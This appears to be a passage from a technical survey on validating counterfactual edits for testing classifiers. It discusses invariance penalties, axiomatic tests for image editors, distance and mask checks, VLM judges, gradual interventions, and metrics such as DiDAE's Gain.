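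Veitch and colleagues trained BERT on Amazon reviews with a penalty for violating one condition or the other, then swapped positive and negative adjectives in test reviews. The penalty that matched the direction of causation made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. When the label caused the text, the wrong penalty made them more sensitive. Neither penalty guarantees invariance, because a predictor can satisfy the condition on average and still change its answer for individual texts. The researcher also has to name $Z$, so this method doesn't discover the intended concept either.

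Later work has used the theorem and qualified its practical importance. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) applies it to data from several sources. A predictor that satisfies the condition for star ratings, with the source as $Z$, keeps its accuracy when the link between source and label changes, as long as the overall share of each label stays the same.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested a different method, *invariant risk minimisation*, in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. This method trains a classifier on several collections of data and penalises it if rescaling its scores would reduce its error on any one of them. They added misleading patterns to texts, or created the patterns by selecting which texts to include, and varied the strength of each pattern between two collections. The method worked both when the text caused the label and when the label caused the text. When they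 reversed the patterns in the test data, it beat ordinary training in all nine experiments, by 7 to 58 percentage points. They conclude that the origin of a misleading pattern matters less than whether its strength varies between collections.

This doesn't refute Veitch and colleagues, whose penalties use a single collection. Grunenwald and colleagues also kept the labels balanced, which their method needs when the label causes the text. They trained only the last layer of a small language model. In a more realistic test, they inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. With ordinary training, accuracy was 87% when the actor's name fitted the review's sentiment and 57% when it didn't. A strong penalty changed these figures to 73% and 67%, but it also lowered accuracy on reviews without an inserted name from 76% to 72%.

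## How can an edit be checked?

Researchers who test or train a classifier on edited inputs rely on the editing program to make only the change they asked for. When the program edits a photograph of a cat to give it elephant skin, they can't compare the result with a correct answer, because nobody has a photograph of the same cat in the same pose with elephant skin. They can only check for properties that a correct edit should have.

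### Null edits, requested values and undoing

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) tests editing programs against three axioms about counterfactuals. Let $a$ be the current values of the listed features of an image $x$, $a'$ the requested values, and $e(x,a,a')$ the image the program returns. The function $A$ returns the true values of the features in an image.

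1. *Composition*: requesting the values that an image already has changes nothing, so $e(x,a,a) = x$.
2. *Effectiveness*: the features take the requested values, so $A(e(x,a,a')) = a'$.
3. *Reversibility*: requesting the old values again restores the original, so $e(e(x,a,a'),a',a) = x$.

Suppose the images have a shape $s$ and a texture $t$, but we list only texture, and a program also flips the shape whenever it has to change the texture.

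| Test | Image $(s,t)$ | Requested texture | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| composition | (0,0) | 0 | (0,0) | nothing changed |
| effectiveness | (0,0) | 1 | (1,1) | texture is 1 |
| reversibility | (1,1) | 0 | (0,0) | original restored |

The program passes all three tests, although it turns a cat into an ordinary elephant when asked only for elephant skin. Monteiro and colleagues cite theorems that the axioms are necessary and sufficient for counterfactuals in a causal model. But passing the tests shows only that the edits are right for *some* set of variables. These edits would be right if the variables were texture and whether shape matches texture, because they change the first and never the second. An edit that should leave shape alone must pass the tests, but it can pass them and still change shape.

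Adding shape to the list exposes the error, since the researcher then requests shape 0 and gets shape 1. Varying the order of the edits can also expose it. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests comparing edits made one after another with the same edits made at once. Suppose we want a cat's outline with elephant skin, and we have a second program that sets shape correctly. Starting from (0,0), setting texture to 1 and then shape to 0 gives (1,1) and then (0,1). In the other order, shape is already 0, so only the texture edit has an effect, and we end with (1,1). The results differ, so at least one program is faulty. But we have to think of shape before we can run this test.

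Reversibility is also a weaker test than it seems. An off-target change can disappear when the program reverses the edit, as when it made the kettle reviews specific and then general again. Some correct edits also can't be reversed. For example, a program that replaces a cat's fur with elephant skin can't put each hair back where it was unless it has stored the original.

### Programs that pass for the wrong reason

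Monteiro and colleagues tried the tests on handwritten digits in random colours. One program returned every image unchanged. It scored perfectly on composition and reversibility, but when they requested a different digit, it produced that digit only 10.5% of the time, which is about chance. Another program ignored the image and drew a new digit with the requested features. It got the digit right 97% of the time but failed the composition and reversibility tests.

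Useful programs have to compromise between these extremes. When Monteiro and colleagues made a face-editing program keep more information from the original photograph, it preserved faces better but was worse at adding or removing a smile. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the three scores can identify the best program only if it scores best on all of them.

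Repeating an edit can reveal damage that is hard to see at first. One program's images were an average distance of 6.0 from the originals after one null edit and 17.4 after ten. The distance was 19.0 for the program that ignored its input, so little of the original image was left after ten null edits. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) doesn't report composition, because that measure is ill-defined for the guided diffusion programs the paper studies. Many current image editors use similar guidance.

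Measuring effectiveness requires a way to read the features, usually another trained network, which can also be wrong. Monteiro and colleagues trained digit and colour readers on images in which colour largely depended on the digit. The digit reader was right 90.7% of the time, compared with 99.2% for one trained on images with independent colours. Resampling the training images to balance the digit-colour combinations raised the first reader's accuracy to 96.7%. The two-bit data has no exceptions to resample, so a "texture reader" trained on ordinary cats and elephants may be reading shape. An edit that changed only the outline would then pass as a change of texture.

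### Small changes

Researchers commonly check the remaining features by measuring how much the whole image changed. Many use LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images by comparing a trained network's internal responses to them. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (Komanduri and Wu, 2026) uses LPIPS to check whether an edit is minimal.

The smallest edit isn't always the cleanest. Suppose a cat covers 4,000 pixels, 250 of them along its outline. A clean texture edit repaints the 3,750 pixels inside. A poor one repaints only half of those and smears all 250 outline pixels, so it changes 2,125 pixels in total and looks better if we count changed pixels.

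Learned scores such as LPIPS have problems related to those of pixel counts. *Alterbute* (2026) points out that two common similarity scores can fall when an edit changes the intended attribute, even if the object is still recognisably the same. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tested another score on computer-generated scenes in which every edit recoloured the requested objects and made no unintended change, but the score for consistency still varied. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) rejects distance scores altogether, because an edit that spreads many small changes over an image scores well but explains nothing.

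### Changes in the right place

Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, check where their edits changed an image. They test vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by asking a model to explain its answer, editing the evidence it cites, and asking the question again. For example, if a model cites an oval ball as evidence for its answer about a sport, they make the ball round.

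Ding and colleagues check an edit by using one program to find the object and another to trace it, which produces a mask. They widen the mask slightly, align the original and edited images, and count the pixels that differ noticeably. They accept the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the mask changed and less than 30% of those outside it did. They retry a failed edit once and discard it if it fails again.

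Checking that pixels outside a widened mask stay the same works well for an object added to a scene, since most of the scene should not change. It is much less useful for texture. If an edit changes a cat's texture, the cat's outline lies inside the widened mask, so a smear there counts as part of the intended change. Lighting is harder still, because it affects the whole image and leaves no region outside the mask to check. Even for an added object, a correct edit may need to change pixels outside the mask, such as those in the object's shadow.

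The 30% limit also allows a lot of background change. *RS-RIE-Bench* (2026), which tests editors on satellite images, reports that Gemini and Wan2.7 kept scenes consistent overall but sometimes slightly altered textures or redrew areas near the edit. Such changes might invalidate a study of texture but not one of traffic.

### Lists of other features

Researchers can use a vision-language model to check whether particular features stayed the same, instead of comparing pixels. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 316 pairs of descriptions that differ in one attribute, such as a colour or a material. The model Gemma estimates the probability that each attribute meant to stay the same is present, before and after the edit. The preservation error is the average change in these probabilities.

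A checklist can catch a change of shape inside the mask, but only if the list includes shape. Komanduri and Wu have a model list an image's main concepts, and their instructions exclude lighting and posture. A portrait could therefore become darker without failing any item. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026) describes a program that writes a checklist from the instruction and the original image, then uses the same list to score every editor in the comparison. This keeps the comparison fair, but the list can't include a side effect that nobody expected.

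The checking model may also have instructions to ignore something important. In *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?*, Tang and Law (2026) edited street photographs to see what changed a program's safety score. Each edit was meant to make one local change, such as removing litter or repainting a crossing. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the photograph still showed the same place and whether the change was local, realistic and recognisably the one requested. It approved 177 of 250 proposed edits. Of the 73 it rejected, 45 showed no visible change at the target and 25 changed other parts of the scene.

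Tang and Law told GPT-5.4 to expect small shifts in tone and resampled textures, and to reject an edit for these only if they changed the meaning of the scene. This is reasonable for a study of litter, but a researcher studying texture who used the same instructions would be telling the judge to overlook changes in the feature being studied.

Retries also raise the chance of accepting a bad edit. Tang and Law allowed up to five attempts at each edit and kept the first that passed. Suppose the editing program can't make some change properly, and the judge approves one bad edit in twenty. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of five bad attempts is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%.

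### Gradual edits

Comparing one edited image with the original can miss how the output changes between the two. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025) gives the example of a young person whose brown hair turns grey and then white. A program that estimates age may guess older as the hair turns grey, but younger again once it is white, since some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown with white could suggest that hair colour has no effect.

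They therefore make a series of images $I_x$ by raising the editor's guidance scale $x$, which controls how strongly it follows the instruction. Their measure of a feature's effect on a classifier $f$ is the average size of the slope over the $n$ images:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x |\nabla_x f(I_x)|.$$

One way to test whether the output varies systematically is to shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and see how often a shuffled series scores as high as the real one.

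In one experiment, an animal's fur was darkened in images shown to three networks that told cats from dogs. One network had learned from ordinary photographs, one from dark cats and light dogs, and one from light cats and dark dogs. The fur edit changed the predictions of both biased networks but not those of the ordinary one. Darkening the background didn't change any network's predictions. The average slope for fur was 0.0099 for the ordinary network and about 0.011 for the biased ones, so this score alone barely separated them. The background's effect was also statistically significant for all three networks, though its slope never exceeded 0.0006.

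A steady trend is good evidence that the output depends on the editor's setting, but the setting may change more than fur colour. Suppose a higher setting darkens the fur and also blurs the ears. A classifier that relies only on the ears would then produce a smooth and highly statistically significant curve. To check for this, a researcher would have to measure the brightness of the fur and the sharpness of the ears in every image. If the output changes at settings too low to blur the ears, the blur can't explain that change.

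Penzel and Denzler had better control when they photographed toy animals on a turntable, because the table set the angle directly. But turning a toy elephant sideways also changes its visible outline, so a turntable cannot change the angle alone.

### What people can see

Ding and colleagues compared their automatic check with the judgments of two people on 128 edits. The check agreed with one person on 89.8% of the edits and with the other on 95.3%, while the two people agreed with each other on 86.7%. This suggests the check is about as reliable as a person, at least for edits to the objects and attributes that models cite.

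Such percentages can overstate how reliable the judgements are when most edits are good. Two people who each approved nine edits in ten at random, without looking at the images, would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%, of them. People also miss changes that a classifier may respond to, such as a faint grid of brighter pixels. Labellers also answer only the questions they are given. For example, people labelled the restaurant reviews for only four aspects.

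### When a meaningless pattern scores well

The October 2026 study by Bender and colleagues shows how much the results of different measures can differ. Their method, DiDAE, uses an existing vision model to turn an image into a list of numbers, changes one component of that list, and produces a new image from the result. In one test, a classifier had to recognise blond hair, but sex predicted hair colour in 98% of the training photographs.

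The table compares DiDAE with SCE, a much slower method that searches for edits using the classifier's gradients, and with DAE, an older, simpler method. A *confirmed flip* is an edit that changed the predictions of both the classifier and a separately trained copy. *Sparsity* is high if the edit mainly changes either hair colour or sex, and *diversity* is high if two edits of the same photograph change different things.

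| Method | Confirmed flips | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 53.6% | 20.8% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| SCE | 96.5% | 29.5% | 22.8% | 23.4% |
| DiDAE | 58.9% | 61.1% | 71.8% | 35.5% |

*Gain* measures how much the edits help repair the classifier. Bender and colleagues retrain it on edits that should not have changed its answer, then test it on real photographs with equal numbers of blond and non-blond men and women. Gain is the share of the classifier's average error that retraining removes. If accuracy rises from 60% to 74.2%, the Gain is 14.2/40, or 35.5%.

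SCE did best on confirmed flips, but it often added masks and unnatural textures to faces. Bender and colleagues warn that a meaningless pattern could pass every measure except Gain. If one pattern fools all classifiers trained on the same data, the separately trained copy will confirm the flip. The pattern may also fool the network whose predictions of hair colour and sex are used to calculate sparsity and diversity. Bender and colleagues consider Gain immune because the classifier learns nothing about hair or sex from a meaningless edit.

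Gain doesn't test single edits, though. Edits that changed both sex and make-up could still produce a high Gain by teaching a classifier to ignore both. Gain also depends on who decides which edits should have left the answer unchanged. The other scores favour DiDAE somewhat, since its components and the network that reads hair colour and sex come from the same labels. DiDAE also fell behind SCE on a synthetic task with squares, where its Gain was 77.0% and SCE's was 90.6%.

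Checking that an edit moved its target doesn't show that it left everything else unchanged. In another experiment, Bender and colleagues looked for components that affected a classifier of railway cars. They counted an edit only if it both changed the classifier's answer and moved the intended component in the requested direction, as measured by analysing the new image. Forty edits to a component called "tracks" passed, but many of them rebuilt the whole scene instead of adding rails, and often left no railway car.

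### When no clean edit is available

A researcher can use several imperfect edits, as long as their side effects differ. If a classifier labels both a style-transferred image and a silhouette cut out of elephant skin as "elephant", neither the wrinkled background of the first nor the missing face of the second explains both results.

Two edits that give different results can still bound a feature's effect. Suppose both add the same elephant skin to a cat, but one also sharpens the cat's outline and raises the score for "elephant" by 0.30, while the other blurs the outline and raises the score by 0.50. If a sharper outline can only lower that score, the effect of the skin alone lies between 0.30 and 0.50.

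Agreement between editors is weaker evidence if their edits may share a fault. Ding and colleagues scored how well Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and explanations fitted the edited images. With one judge, the score was 0.61 for one editor's images and 0.60 for another's. With a second judge, the scores were 0.53 and 0.54. The choice of editor hardly affected these scores, but two editors trained on similar photographs may add the same unrequested details, and averaging their results wouldn't remove that error.

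If a side effect can't be avoided, a researcher may be able to bound its influence. Suppose a texture edit also smears outlines, and that much smearing alone never changes the "elephant" score by more than 0.10. If the edit raises the score by 0.40, the effect of texture is between 0.30 and 0.50, assuming the smearing matters no more on elephant skin than on fur. This bound covers only the side effects the researcher has found.

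Unless checks have ruled out the edit's other changes as the cause, the conclusion should name the edit, as in "style transfer with this elephant photograph changed the label of 60 cats in 100". The conclusion "the classifier relies on texture" also requires that the other changes didn't matter. Tang and Law make a similar distinction on a poster about their study, where they write that "a score-changing edit is not automatically evidence."

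The conclusion should also say which inputs the edit worked on. Repairs to street lighting passed Tang and Law's checks only 30% of the time, leaving eight edited photographs. The safety score fell by an average of 0.23 points out of 10, with a confidence interval that included zero. That average applies only to the eight scenes with convincing repairs, which may not be the streets where better lighting would matter most.
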